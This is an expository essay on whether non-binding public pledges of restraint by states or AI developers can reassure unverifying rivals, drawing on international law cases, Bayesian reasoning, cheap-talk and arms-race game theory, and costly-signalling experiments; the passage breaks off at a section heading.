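# Can non-binding public pledges reassure a rival that cannot verify them?

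## What these pledges are and what it means to believe one

A non-binding public pledge of restraint is a government's or company's open and voluntary promise to a rival that it will not harm the rival or exploit an advantage over it. A state may pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, or to end a series of weapons tests. A company building advanced AI may pledge to slow down if it pulls ahead of its competitors. The speaker has to give something up to keep the pledge, no outside body can enforce it, and the rival can check only part of what the speaker does.

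Political scientists call such a pledge an assurance, meaning an attempt by one party (the sender) to persuade another (the receiver) that the sender will not harm or exploit it. A receiver that does not rely on the pledge hedges, which can mean arming, racing to build the same thing or, at worst, striking first. Hedging is expensive and can frighten the sender in turn. *Security Assurances* (Knopf, 2010) describes this problem, which scholars call the security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and respond, and the result can be the conflict that the first state armed to avoid. A believable assurance would spare both sides the expense, but a sender planning an attack has every reason to use the same words.

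### Assurances and their neighbours

These pledges are unilateral, meaning that the sender does not wait for a promise in return, though it may well hope for one. They are public, so people other than the receiver can notice a breach. They are non-binding, in a sense explained below. And the receiver cannot fully verify them, meaning that it cannot fully check for itself, through inspectors or sensors, that the sender is keeping its word.

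An assurance is a statement that a harm will not follow, whereas a threat is a statement that one will. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, distinguishes states that seek to reassure, which try to signal that their goals are compatible with the other side's, from states that bargain by coercion, which try to exaggerate the incompatibility because looking hard to satisfy gives them leverage. A state making a dishonest threat therefore exaggerates its hostility, while one making a dishonest assurance hides it. Something that makes a threat believable need not make an assurance believable, and may make it less so.

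Still, the two often come together. Knopf cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the target also believes that stopping will keep it safe, since a target that expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop.

A treaty differs from a public pledge in that each party consents to duties of its own. A unilateral declaration puts no duty on others unless they clearly accept one, according to the guiding principles of the International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body of jurists that works to codify international law. A security guarantee differs because it is a promise to fight on an ally's behalf. The ally fears abandonment and the rival fears attack, so the same arsenal can calm the ally while it alarms the rival. A private promise may use the same words as a public one, but only the receiver can catch the sender breaking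 it.

Knopf sorts the ways in which scholars and officials use the word "assurance" into four kinds:

- Deterrence-related assurance is the "and if you stop, I won't" half of a threat.
- Alliance-related assurance tells friends that the sender will stand by them. The administration of George W. Bush used the word in this sense in its defence review of 2001.
- Reassurance is the attempt to persuade another state that one has no aggressive intentions toward it.
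- Assurances related to the Non-Proliferation Treaty go to countries that have given up nuclear weapons. Positive ones promise help if someone threatens or attacks those countries with nuclear weapons, and negative ones promise not to use or threaten to use such weapons against them.

Pledges to a rival are a form of reassurance. They overlap with nuclear security assurances, since a nuclear power that promises not to attack a non-nuclear adversary is offering both. Much of the historical record comes from these nuclear cases, and Knopf calls nuclear proliferation the only policy area in which states have used security assurances widely. In 2010 he also judged that assurances were perhaps the least studied means by which states try to influence one another's security policy.

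### What "non-binding" means

A pledge is non-binding if no court, treaty body or other third party can enforce it. The line between binding and non-binding pledges is unclear for states, because a state can put itself under a legal obligation just by making a statement.

The hard case concerns French nuclear tests in the South Pacific. From 1966 France tested nuclear devices in the atmosphere there in most years, mainly at Mururoa atoll, some 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia objected to the fallout. In January 1973 it asked France for a formal assurance that the tests would stop, received none, and went to court. French officials then began making public statements about the tests. In June 1974 the President's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. In July the President told a press conference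 that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the Minister of Defence said twice that there would be none in 1975. France never appeared in the proceedings, and no French official had offered Australia anything resembling a contract.

In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, the International Court of Justice (1974) nevertheless held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France. It reasoned that a public declaration binds a state that intends to be bound by it, even if no other state makes a promise in return, accepts the declaration or replies. The Court added that not every unilateral act creates an obligation, and that judges should read narrowly any statement by which a state limits its own freedom.

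Australia had not taken the French statements as a promise. On 26 September 1974 its Attorney-General told the Senate that the latest one fell "far short of an undertaking" and that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. His government argued that saying tests would go underground was different from saying that none would take place above ground. The Court replied that it had to form its own view of what France meant, and it found a binding commitment where the party that most wanted one had found nothing it could rely on. A pledge can have legal force without credibility, or credibility without legal force.

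This case supports only limited conclusions. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the Court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal, and that the nuclear powers might well have ignored a ruling against them. Finding a promise in the French statements let the judges declare that Australia had obtained what it sought. A breach would also have been unusually hard to hide, because Australia was already recording fallout on its own territory. Its doubts were about what France had promised. Breaches of most pledges that matter between rivals would be easier to hide.

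Twelve years later, a chamber of the same court, the International Court of Justice, took a narrower view in *Frontier Dispute (Burkina Faso/Republic of Mali)* (1986). The case concerned a border but also involved a unilateral act by one of the two governments. The chamber interpreted the act in light of all the factual circumstances, including whether the government could have bound itself by other means. If a government could have made an ordinary agreement but did not, that is some reason to think it did not intend to be bound. The chamber found no sign that anyone had intended a legal undertaking, and the International Law Commission quotes its remark that "it all depends on the intention of the State in question".

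The Commission's 2006 principles combine these points. A declaration binds a state only if its terms are clear and specific and the person making it has the authority to commit the state, as heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do by virtue of office. If its scope is in doubt, it is read narrowly. A state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on what the declaration says about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Commission also looked at the statements that the five permanent members of the Security Council, all nuclear powers, made to the Conference on Disarmament in April 1995. Non-nuclear states had doubted that these bound anyone, and the Commission remarks in a footnote that the content of the statements bears out their doubts.

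The 1974 rule is still in use. In November 2023 the Court held that pledges by Azerbaijan about the safety and rights of the residents of Nagorno-Karabakh "are binding and create legal obligations", as RFE/RL reported. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Koroma* notes that the Court cited *Nuclear Tests* for the point. But Azerbaijan's representative had made those pledges to the judges at a hearing, while asking them to reject Armenia's request for emergency measures, and not in a speech addressed to nobody in particular. Governments generally want to be able to make such speeches without binding themselves. A document from the International Law Commission's work on the topic records a concern for acting "without feeling constrained by the possibility of having to accept legal commitments".

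A state's pledge can be non-binding because the state never meant to bind itself or because it spoke too vaguely to do so. A pledge can also be legally binding but non-binding in practice, because nobody can compel the state to keep it. A receiver worried about a surprise attack will care little which of these applies. Whether a pledge is binding is a different question for companies, because the Court's rule and the Commission's principles concern declarations by states.

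### Making, keeping and breaking

A pledge can involve at least three kinds of loss, which fall on different senders at different times. People often call a pledge credible because it is "costly" without saying which kind they mean.

Making a pledge can create problems for the sender immediately, whether or not it later keeps the pledge. A president who promises restraint, for example, may have to confront angry generals that same week. Keeping the pledge means giving up what restraint rules out, such as developing a new missile or exploiting a company's lead. Breaking it can bring penalties from voters, allies, courts or customers.

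Making the pledge took France about as much effort as holding a press conference. Keeping it was probably a modest burden, since France itself said its programme had reached the point where it could continue underground. The consequences of breaking it presumably became more serious with the judgment, because any state could now describe a new atmospheric test as a violation of law.

The fact that a pledge would require a large sacrifice is not in itself evidence of sincerity, because a sender that intends to cheat does not expect to make the sacrifice. If two governments promise not to build a weapon they badly want, and only one means it, the honest one gives up the weapon while the other gives up only what it must to keep up appearances until it is ready. The dishonest government also gains a rival who has relaxed. A large sacrifice can even count against a pledge, since it gives the sender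 more reason to break it. It can count in the pledge's favour if the sender starts making the sacrifice immediately and visibly, because a dishonest sender would then have to make it too.

### How much belief is enough

Suppose that senders have one of two dispositions, or types, which the receiver cannot observe directly. A restrained sender would keep the pledge, and an aggressive one would exploit a receiver that trusted it. The receiver loses nothing if it trusts a restrained sender, 100 if it trusts an aggressive one, and 20 if it hedges, whichever type it faces. Only the ratio of 100 to 20 matters.

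If p is the chance that the sender is aggressive, the receiver loses 100 × p on average by trusting and 20 for certain by hedging, so it should trust only if p is at most 20%. If p starts at 35%, trusting would bring an average loss of 35, so without further evidence the receiver hedges.

Now the sender makes its pledge. What this does to the receiver's belief depends on how likely each type was to make it. Call that likelihood a for the aggressive type and r for the restrained type. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance that the sender is aggressive:

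p after the pledge = 0.35a / (0.35a + 0.65r)

This probability is at most 0.20 only if 0.28a is at most 0.13r, so a/r can be at most about 0.46. The pledge therefore reassures the rival only if an aggressive sender is at most about 46% as likely to make it as a restrained one. For example, if 1,000 possible senders include 350 aggressive and 650 restrained ones, and all the restrained senders and 161 of the aggressive ones make the pledge, then 161 of the 811 pledges are false, just under 20%.

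If both types make the pledge equally often, the receiver learns nothing and still puts the chance of aggression at 35%. Game theorists call this outcome a pooling equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, the types behave differently; if only restrained senders make the pledge, the receiver's estimate drops to zero when it sees one. Knopf summarises the political scientist Andrew Kydd's account of how states might reach a separating equilibrium. The sender needs a signal that demands more sacrifice than an expansionist state would accept, but not so much that it leaves the sender open to attack by a greedy receiver. Even a message that any type can send without sacrifice, which economists call cheap talk, may carry some information under the right conditions.

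Most real cases probably lie between the two extremes, where a pledge can change what the receiver believes without changing what it does. If an aggressive sender is half as likely as a restrained one to make the pledge, the receiver's estimate of the chance that the sender is aggressive falls from 35% to about 21%. That is a large drop, but the receiver still hedges, so anyone who measured only the change in opinion would mistakenly count the pledge as a success.

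If the aggressive sender is a quarter as likely to make the pledge, the estimate falls to about 12% and the receiver should trust. Suppose that every restrained sender makes the pledge. In nearly 9 cases out of 100, the receiver will trust a liar and lose 100, and in about 26 it will meet a silent sender and hedge. Its average loss is 14, against 20 if it had ignored pledges and always hedged. A receiver with the right policy can still be fooled now and then, so a false pledge does not by itself prove that the receiver was naive. A pledge is credible in this sense if it makes the receiver confident enough to trust, which can be well short of certain.

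Silence is also informative. If 80% of restrained senders and 20% of aggressive ones make the pledge, the receiver's estimate that a silent sender is aggressive rises from 35% to about 68%. This pressures all senders to make the pledge, including aggressive ones, and the pledge becomes less informative as more aggressive senders make it.

The required ratio depends heavily on both the receiver's initial estimate and the stakes. A receiver that starts at an even chance of aggression needs the aggressive type to be no more than 25% as likely as the peaceful type to make the pledge, and one that starts at 80% needs about 6%. If the loss from exploitation were 400 instead of 100, the threshold would drop from 20% to 5%, and the pledge that brought the estimate down to 12% would no longer suffice, even though the sender had done nothing differently. If hedging carried a larger loss, say 30 because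 it risks provoking a war, the threshold would rise to 30% with the loss from exploitation still at 100, and a much weaker pledge would be enough.

These calculations assume that hedging protects the receiver completely, which it seldom does. If an aggressive sender could still inflict a loss of 50 on a receiver that had hedged, hedging would protect less, the threshold would be 40%, and a receiver starting at 35% would trust without any pledge. The calculations also assume that the receiver hedges only out of fear. Knopf, drawing on earlier work on deterrence, distinguishes insecure states from greedy ones, which arm to take something. A greedy receiver has no reason to stop arming, however unlikely it thinks the sender is to be aggressive.

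## When words alone can carry information

If a government gives up nothing by making a pledge and nobody will punish a breach, restrained and aggressive governments will both make it, since both want the rival to relax. This is called pooling, and it leaves the receiver in the earlier example at 35%. Better drafting does not help, because an aggressive government would use any wording that reassured the rival.

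Words alone can carry information when the sender has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when her employer does not. If she would enjoy a demanding job only if she were able, and would be miserable in it otherwise, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she would want it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from what she says. A government promising restraint to a rival is usually in this second position, because it wants to be believed whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

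Even honest talk can fail to inform, because a receiver who expects meaningless messages will ignore them, and a sender who expects to be ignored has no reason to send meaningful ones. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one exists in every game where messages don't directly affect payoffs. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to deceive each other, since people normally start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker wants to be believed. Still, because this equilibrium always exists, the models below can show that talk may inform a rival but not that it must.

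### Partly shared interests

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that words alone can convey part of what a sender knows, even when the receiver can't fully trust the sender. In the model, an informed sender speaks and a receiver then acts. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under the paper's assumptions, the most informative exchange tells the receiver more as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

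A small example shows why vagueness helps. Suppose that a government's restraint is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. The government wants its rival's guess to be 10 points above the truth, and cares only about how close the guess is to that target. An exact claim is useless, because the rival would subtract 10 to correct for exaggeration and the government, expecting this, would add another 10. But suppose that the government can say only "low" or "high", and that the rival takes "low" to mean under 30. The rival's best guess is then 15 after "low" and 65 after "high". A government at 20 wants the rival to guess 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it says "low". A government at 40 wants a guess of 50, so it says "high". Neither gains by lying, because the false answer would move the rival's guess further from the one it wants.

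If the government wanted to look 25 points better than it was, no such pair of messages would work. A government that wants to look as harmless as possible, whatever the truth, wants to exaggerate without limit, so even vague language cannot make its pledge credible.

### A promise that the speaker would want to keep

So far, only the sender has had private information and only the receiver has had to decide what to do. Rivals both have to act, so it also matters what each side would do if it were sure the other would hold back. The table shows two games from Farrell and Rabin, with their labels changed to "holding back" and "arming". Higher numbers are better.

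| | Both hold back | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 each | 8 for the one that arms, 5 for the other | 6 each |
| Stag hunt | 9 each | 8 for the one that arms, 0 for the other | 7 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government is better off arming whatever its rival does. But in the stag hunt, a government that is sure its rival won't arm does best by not arming either, so it arms only when it doubts the rival's restraint.

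Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to keep it once the other side believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the other side to believe it when it is true and only then. "I'm off to the restaurant on the corner", said to a friend one hopes to dine with, passes both tests. A promise of restraint in a prisoner's dilemma fails both, because the speaker would arm even if believed and would want to be believed even while arming. The listener would also arm whether or not it believed the promise.

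The stag hunt looks more hopeful, and many theorists had assumed that players who could talk would agree on the outcome best for both. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using the stag hunt in the table. A promise to hold back is self-committing there, since a government that expects its rival to hold back gets 9 by doing the same and 8 by arming. But a government that has already decided to arm also wants its rival to believe the promise, because it gets 8 if the rival holds back and 7 if the rival arms. It would promise restraint whatever it planned, so Aumann concluded that an agreement to hold back "conveys no information about what the players will do".

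The listener must be very confident that the other side will hold back before doing the same. If q is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back yields 9q on average and arming yields 8q + 7(1 − q), so holding back makes sense only if q is at least 7/8. If the risk of betrayal is greater than one in eight, the listener does better by arming, even though both sides would be better off if neither armed.

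In 1988, Farrell had already partly answered Aumann's objection. He found the argument compelling if a player chooses its move before its message, but thought matters "rather unclear" if the message comes first. A player that has not yet decided may reason that its promise will probably be believed, in which case it does best to keep it. Farrell and Rabin later accepted that Aumann's argument had force, but still suspected that talk would do "a good deal" to get the two hunters to cooperate. John Harsanyi had earlier helped build a theory in which rational players choose the outcome that is best for all of them. By 1995, partly because of Aumann's argument, he preferred to select the outcome that is safer when players are unsure of each other.

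### Promises in the laboratory

Part of the dispute is about how people behave, which economists have tested with students playing for small sums. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) put players in Barcelona into new pairs for each of ten rounds and had one member of each pair mark on paper which move he or she intended to make. In the version with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, both players cooperated in 86% of pairs with messages and 17% without. Two variants in which cooperating required less confidence gave almost the same results.

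Honesty alone does not explain those players' behaviour. When Charness gave others a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of the messages promised cooperation, but the senders kept only about one such promise in ten. Charness's results also supported Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to commit to a move before writing the message, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction, and the outcomes were not dramatically different from those without messages. This makes real pledges harder to interpret, because the rival rarely knows whether the sender has already decided what to do.

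A Manchester experiment gave Aumann much more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) compared two stag hunt games in which both players announced their intentions by computer. In one, a player who chose the safe move earned the same whatever the partner did, so had no reason to mislead. In the other, as in Aumann's example, a player who chose the safe move earned more if the partner took the risk.

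| | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, with messages | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to mislead | 2% | 70% | 87% |
| Reason to mislead | 5.5% | 18.5% | 45% |

Players promised cooperation about equally often in both games, but they were less likely to mean it in the second. Cooperating in the second game requires slightly more confidence that the other player will cooperate too (87.5% against 80%). However, people played the two games much alike when they could not send messages, so this small difference in risk probably does not explain why their promises were less sincere.

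It is unclear why promises achieved so much in Barcelona and so little in Manchester. The Barcelona messages were handwritten and came from one side only, while the Manchester messages were typed and came from both. Two-way messages should, if anything, have worked better. Charness reports a 1992 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, using a game that didn't tempt players to mislead each other, in which two-way messages produced the best joint outcome 90% of the time and one-way messages 53%.

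All these players also knew each other's payoffs, so they did not have to wonder whether a partner would rather exploit them than cooperate. That is a government's main uncertainty about a rival. The experiments show that a non-binding promise can sometimes help two parties coordinate when each knows the other wants the same outcome, but a rivalry with hidden motives requires a different model.

### How a little fear makes an arms race certain

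*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets a payoff of zero. Building puts a financial or political burden on a government, and only that government knows how large its burden is. A government that builds alone also makes a gain, while its unarmed rival suffers a heavy loss. Each government's burden is set at random, independently of the other's. Even the largest possible burden is smaller than the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, so either government would build if it were sure that the other would.

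Almost all of these governments would still prefer that neither side built. The exceptions, called committed armers here, are governments whose cost of building is below the gain from being the only one to build. They build regardless of what the rival does.

A numerical example shows how these few affect everyone else. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the gain from building alone is 1 and the loss from being caught unarmed is 200, then 1% of governments are committed armers. For the others, a 1% risk of losing 200 is an expected loss of 2, and building would also bring an expected gain of nearly 1, so every government with a cost up to about 3 builds. The risk of meeting an armed rival is now 3%, which is enough to make governments with costs up to about 7 build. Repeating the step raises the share that builds to about 15%, then 31%, 62% and finally 100%. The arms race is certain,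 even though 99% of governments would have held back if they had been sure their rival would too.

The fear spreads to everyone if the distribution of arming costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. It requires that, for any cost c, the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, is at least c. An even spread of costs satisfies this. The condition fails if governments with low arming costs are rare enough, and the fear then stops spreading before it reaches everyone.

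The spiral also stops if some governments would stay unarmed even against an armed rival. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, allow for such governments in a simpler version of the model. If the loss from being caught unarmed fell from 200 to 50 in the example, half of all governments would be of this kind, and only about 2% would build. The spiral also cannot take hold if everyone knows the motives of even one of the two governments.

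### Who says what

Suppose now that both governments announce "Hawk" or "Dove" at the same time before they act. The announcements are not binding and have no direct effect on either government's payoff. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is again certain if peaceful governments are supposed to say "Dove" and tougher ones "Hawk". Saying "Hawk" alerts the rival, so the toughest governments would rather say "Dove".

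The arrangement that works has the toughest and the most peaceful governments saying the same thing, while those in between own up. With the numbers above, the paper's equations give roughly these groups:

| Cost of building | Share of governments | Announcement | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 (very tough, including the committed armers) | 7% | Dove | Builds |
| 7 to 19 (fairly tough) | 11% | Hawk | Holds back if the rival also said "Hawk", otherwise builds |
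| Above 19 (normal) | 81% | Dove | Holds back if the rival also said "Dove", otherwise builds |

A fairly tough government, with a cost of 12, does better by saying "Hawk" than "Dove", because knowing what the rival will do is worth more to it than lulling the rival. If it says "Hawk", neither side builds against another self-declared hawk, since each has shown that it is not a committed armer, and both build against a dove. Its average loss is about 10.6. If it said "Dove" and then built anyway, it would lose about 11.2, because it would pay for the weapon every time and gain little from surprise. If it said "Dove" and trusted other doves, it would lose nearly 16, mostly because of the occasional very tough rival.

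A very tough government wants the rival unarmed and cares little about anything else, so it announces "Dove" to pass as one. The normal government knows this, and when it hears "Dove", it puts the chance of facing a very tough rival at about 8%. At that chance, its average loss from holding back is about 16. Building would bring a loss of more than 18 and a gain of less than 1, so it holds back. Before the announcements, fear had spread from the very tough governments through the fairly tough ones to the rest. It no longer reaches the rest because the fairly tough governments have identified themselves.

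In this example, talk raises the chance that both sides hold back from zero to about 68%. Both still arm in just over 20% of cases, and in nearly 12% a very tough government arms alone against a normal one that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can prevent any arms races only if governments committed to arming sometimes deceive others by passing as peaceful.

Two leaders illustrate these groups. The example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who accepted a limit on his fleet in a 1935 naval accord with Britain but did not intend to respect it. The example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases make the pattern easier to picture, but they don't test the model because they were picked to fit it.

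Under the theorem, the probability of an arms race falls close to zero if the share of committed armers is "sufficiently small". The largest share at which this equilibrium exists can be calculated from the equations once the other quantities are fixed. If costs are spread evenly and the loss from being caught unarmed is twice the highest cost, the limit is 1 government in 27. At that limit, both sides hold back a little less than half the time. At 1 in 1,000, they do so about 88% of the time. Other assumptions would change these numbers, but the condition is clearly demanding.

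### When the doubt is about the weapons

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a much more pessimistic result by changing what the governments are unsure of. In their model, both governments are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence, but neither has hidden motives. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if it favours attack and a stag hunt if it favours defence. Each government gets its own estimate of this balance, and at least one of the estimates contains a small error.

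In a stag hunt with Aumann's payoffs, a government needs to be 7/8 sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. A government arms if its estimate clearly favours attack. If its estimate is just above that range, it thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be lower or higher. It therefore sees only about an even chance of restraint, so it arms too. This raises the threshold below which governments arm, and the same reasoning applies to a government just above the new threshold, and so on without end. Both governments may be certain that they are in a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, and still arm because doubt remains a few levels further up in their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

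Acharya and Ramsay then let the governments talk. If only one can send messages, chosen from any finite list, neither ever holds back. If both can send messages but each has only two to choose from, the probability of cooperation is still zero, provided that matching a rival's restraint is only slightly better than exploiting it. In a variant where the estimates move in whole steps, no amount of talk from either side helps.

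Talk works in Baliga and Sjöström's model because governments have different costs of arming, so some of them value certainty about the rival more than they value deceiving it. It fails in Acharya and Ramsay's model, where governments do not differ in this way and none has a special reason to be candid. However, Acharya and Ramsay have not ruled out that some richer form of talk would work in their model. The two governments can also cooperate without any talk if the stag hunt's payoffs make restraint the less risky choice, meaning that each needs less than a 50% chance of its rival's restraint to choose restraint itself.

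### Which rivalries leave room for words

Whether a pledge can reassure a rival depends largely on the advantage of moving first. If a surprise attack or an early lead is valuable enough, a government will pursue it even when sure of its rival's restraint. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which words are useless. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about wars that begin because each side sees a large gain in striking first. A government judging a rival's non-binding pledge should therefore start by considering what the rival would do if it felt completely safe.

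If the government would probably hold back, its pledge may carry some information, but only if governments that would arm regardless are very rare. The receiver in the running example starts with a 35% chance that its rival is aggressive. If committed armers were anywhere near that common, the talk that worked above would fail. Words work best between two governments that already trust each other fairly well and mainly worry that the other will arm out of fear. Even then, words can help only if the doubt is about intentions. A sincere account of motives does not address a worry that a new technology may favour the attacker.

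The hopeful model also requires both sides to speak and both to act. The information comes from how their announcements match, and the candid hawks tell the truth because they want to coordinate with the other side's answer. A unilateral pledge has no answer to match, so it is closer to the one-sided talk that failed in Acharya and Ramsay's model. One-way promises in Barcelona worked far better than theory predicted, but they were made between students who had nothing to fear from each other beyond losing some pesetas.

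## What it costs to make, keep or break a pledge

A government that doubts its rival's motives usually wants to see the rival give something up. How much this proves depends on when the loss comes and which kind of rival it hurts. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) described two ways leaders can back up their words. They can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops, which they can't recover whatever they do next. Or they can tie their hands by committing themselves so publicly that voters will punish them if they don't follow through. They lose nothing this way if they keep the commitment.

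In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war, presumably because leaders who have committed themselves publicly find it hard to back down. Fearon also admitted he was puzzled that the model's reasoning against bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case.

The sender in this model wants to show a challenger that it will fight. Not all of the costs that make such a threat believable also make an assurance believable.

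### Paying up front

A leader who cares a lot about a territory will sacrifice more to keep it than a leader who cares little, so a large enough sacrifice distinguishes the two. With assurances, however, the sender that the receiver most wants to rule out is often the one that would sacrifice the most.

Suppose being trusted is worth 30 to a restrained government because its rival stops arming. It is worth 80 to an aggressive government, which gets the same 30 and another 50 from exploiting the rival. If making the pledge means giving up something worth 20, both governments make it. If it means giving up 40, only the aggressive one does, and the pledge becomes a warning sign. Above 80, neither does. No sacrifice deters only the aggressive government unless the restrained one values being trusted more than the aggressive one does, for example because it dreads an arms race that the aggressive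 one expects to win.

An up-front loss can still make a pledge credible if it is larger for an aggressive government than for a restrained one. Suppose being believed is worth 30 to the restrained government and 80 to the aggressive one. If both scrapped their landing craft, the restrained government might lose 10 because it has no plans to invade, while the aggressive one might lose 90 because it needs them for an invasion. Scrapping them would then gain the restrained government 20 overall and lose the aggressive one 10, so only the restrained one does it. The rival should therefore look at how much more an aggressor would lose by the act, and give little weight to the total loss.

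### Paying for a breach

A penalty for breaking a pledge can make it safe to trust a sender without revealing anything about the sender's type. Suppose the aggressive government would gain 50 by exploiting its rival but lose 60 in votes and alliances by breaking its word. It will keep the pledge, and it will be happy to make it because it still gets the 30 from a rival that stops arming. Since both types make the pledge, the receiver's estimate that the sender is aggressive stays at 35%, but the receiver can trust the sender because both types will also keep the pledge.

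A penalty of only 40 would not deter the aggressive government, which would still gain by making the pledge and then breaking it.

A receiver rarely knows exactly what an aggressor stands to gain, but even a rough idea can help. If the gain is spread evenly from 0 to 100 among aggressive governments, a penalty of 60 for breaking the pledge restrains six in ten of them. This lowers the chance that the sender will cheat from 35% to 14%, below the 20% at which the receiver in the running example starts to trust.

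Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that scholars often confused commitment with signalling until Fearon separated them. The difference matters most when the penalty for breaking a pledge disappears. If voters lose interest in the pledge, a receiver that relied on their anger is back at 35%, however many years of good behaviour it has seen, while one that watched its rival scrap the landing craft keeps what it learned about the rival's plans.

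### Two more ways to pay

Fearon's two costs differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on what the sender does later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these two properties can combine in four ways, and that scholars had studied only two of them. He called the others reducible costs and installment costs. A reducible cost is one that the sender pays now but can recover by keeping its word. An installment cost is a fixed expense that will fall due in future whatever the sender does. Quek wrote about threats, but each cost has a counterpart for assurances:

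| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The amount depends on whether the sender keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk cost: a president loses the support of the generals by announcing a test ban | Reducible cost: a government converts a missile factory to make tractors, and earns the money back only if it leaves the factory converted |
| Paid later | Installment cost: a government disbands its missile force and owes the soldiers pensions for decades, even if it rearms | Tied hands: a prime minister will face a revolt in parliament if the tests resume |

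When President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also announced the evacuation of American families from the base at Guantanamo. Quek treats this as a reducible cost, because the effort of moving the families would prove worthwhile if war came. The evacuation reduced the harm war would do to the United States, which made its threat to fight more believable. The same evacuation by a government that had just promised not to attack would alarm its rival. Quek also quotes Carl Spaatz, a US Air Force chief of staff, who thought that Soviet shelter-building for civilians could be among "the most significant indicators of its intentions". To support an assurance, spending has to make restraint less burdensome or an attack more so.

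The sender may stop paying installments. Quek distinguishes expenses that the sender cannot escape from those it could abandon, and he notes that expenses it could abandon may need to be backed by a penalty to be credible. Even a dependable installment may count for less than a payment made today, because people tend to discount the future.

Most real acts involve several of these costs at once. Quek estimates that the special facilities for American nuclear weapons at allied air bases cost $384 million, a sunk cost, and that the upkeep of a single base costs roughly $260 million a year, paid in installments. Combining costs can also change the theory's conclusions. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, and it also raises the chance of winning a war. Slantchev put both effects into one model in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) and found that bluffing was possible,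 although Fearon had ruled it out for each cost by itself.

Quek's grid has no separate category for the cost of keeping a pledge. Like a penalty for breaking the pledge, this cost comes after the pledge is made and depends on what the sender does, but it gives the sender a reason to break the pledge rather than keep it.

### Which costs persuade people

In December 2017, Quek tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Participants read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each then read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and judged how likely X was to carry out the threat. Their answers were scored from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). About 140 people read each version.

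| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost was no more convincing than no cost, except when X could recover it. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might make the sender seem not determined enough to send a stronger one, which could explain this result. High costs were more convincing, although the evidence for installments is weak. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between high installments and none about 15% of the time.

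Quek concluded that only reducible costs improve credibility even when they are low, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. When the cost is zero, all four wordings describe the same situation, yet the scores range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is bigger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. The reducible and tied-hands versions also leave X with the same choice if it has to decide whether to fight. X ends up with no loss if it carries out the threat and loses 2 or 10 if it does not. People scored these two versions almost identically at both low and high cost. The apparent advantage of reducible costs comes from the unusually low score people gave that wording at zero cost, which may reflect the phrasing more than the mechanism.

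People may also say that a signal is credible without acting on it. In earlier experiments by Quek, participants played a game for money in which some could pay to back up a threat. Those with more reason to fight were more likely to pay, but the threatened players gave way equally often whether or not the other side had paid.

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) surveyed decision makers from the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected their assessments of another country's resolve, as they did the public's. This lessens the concern that leaders might judge such signals differently from Quek's sample. But both studies measured whether people believed that a country was determined, and a receiver could be sure of its rival's determination without being reassured. The landing craft example suggests that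 sunk costs, in particular, may work less well for assurances than they did in these studies.

### Pledges that are expensive to keep

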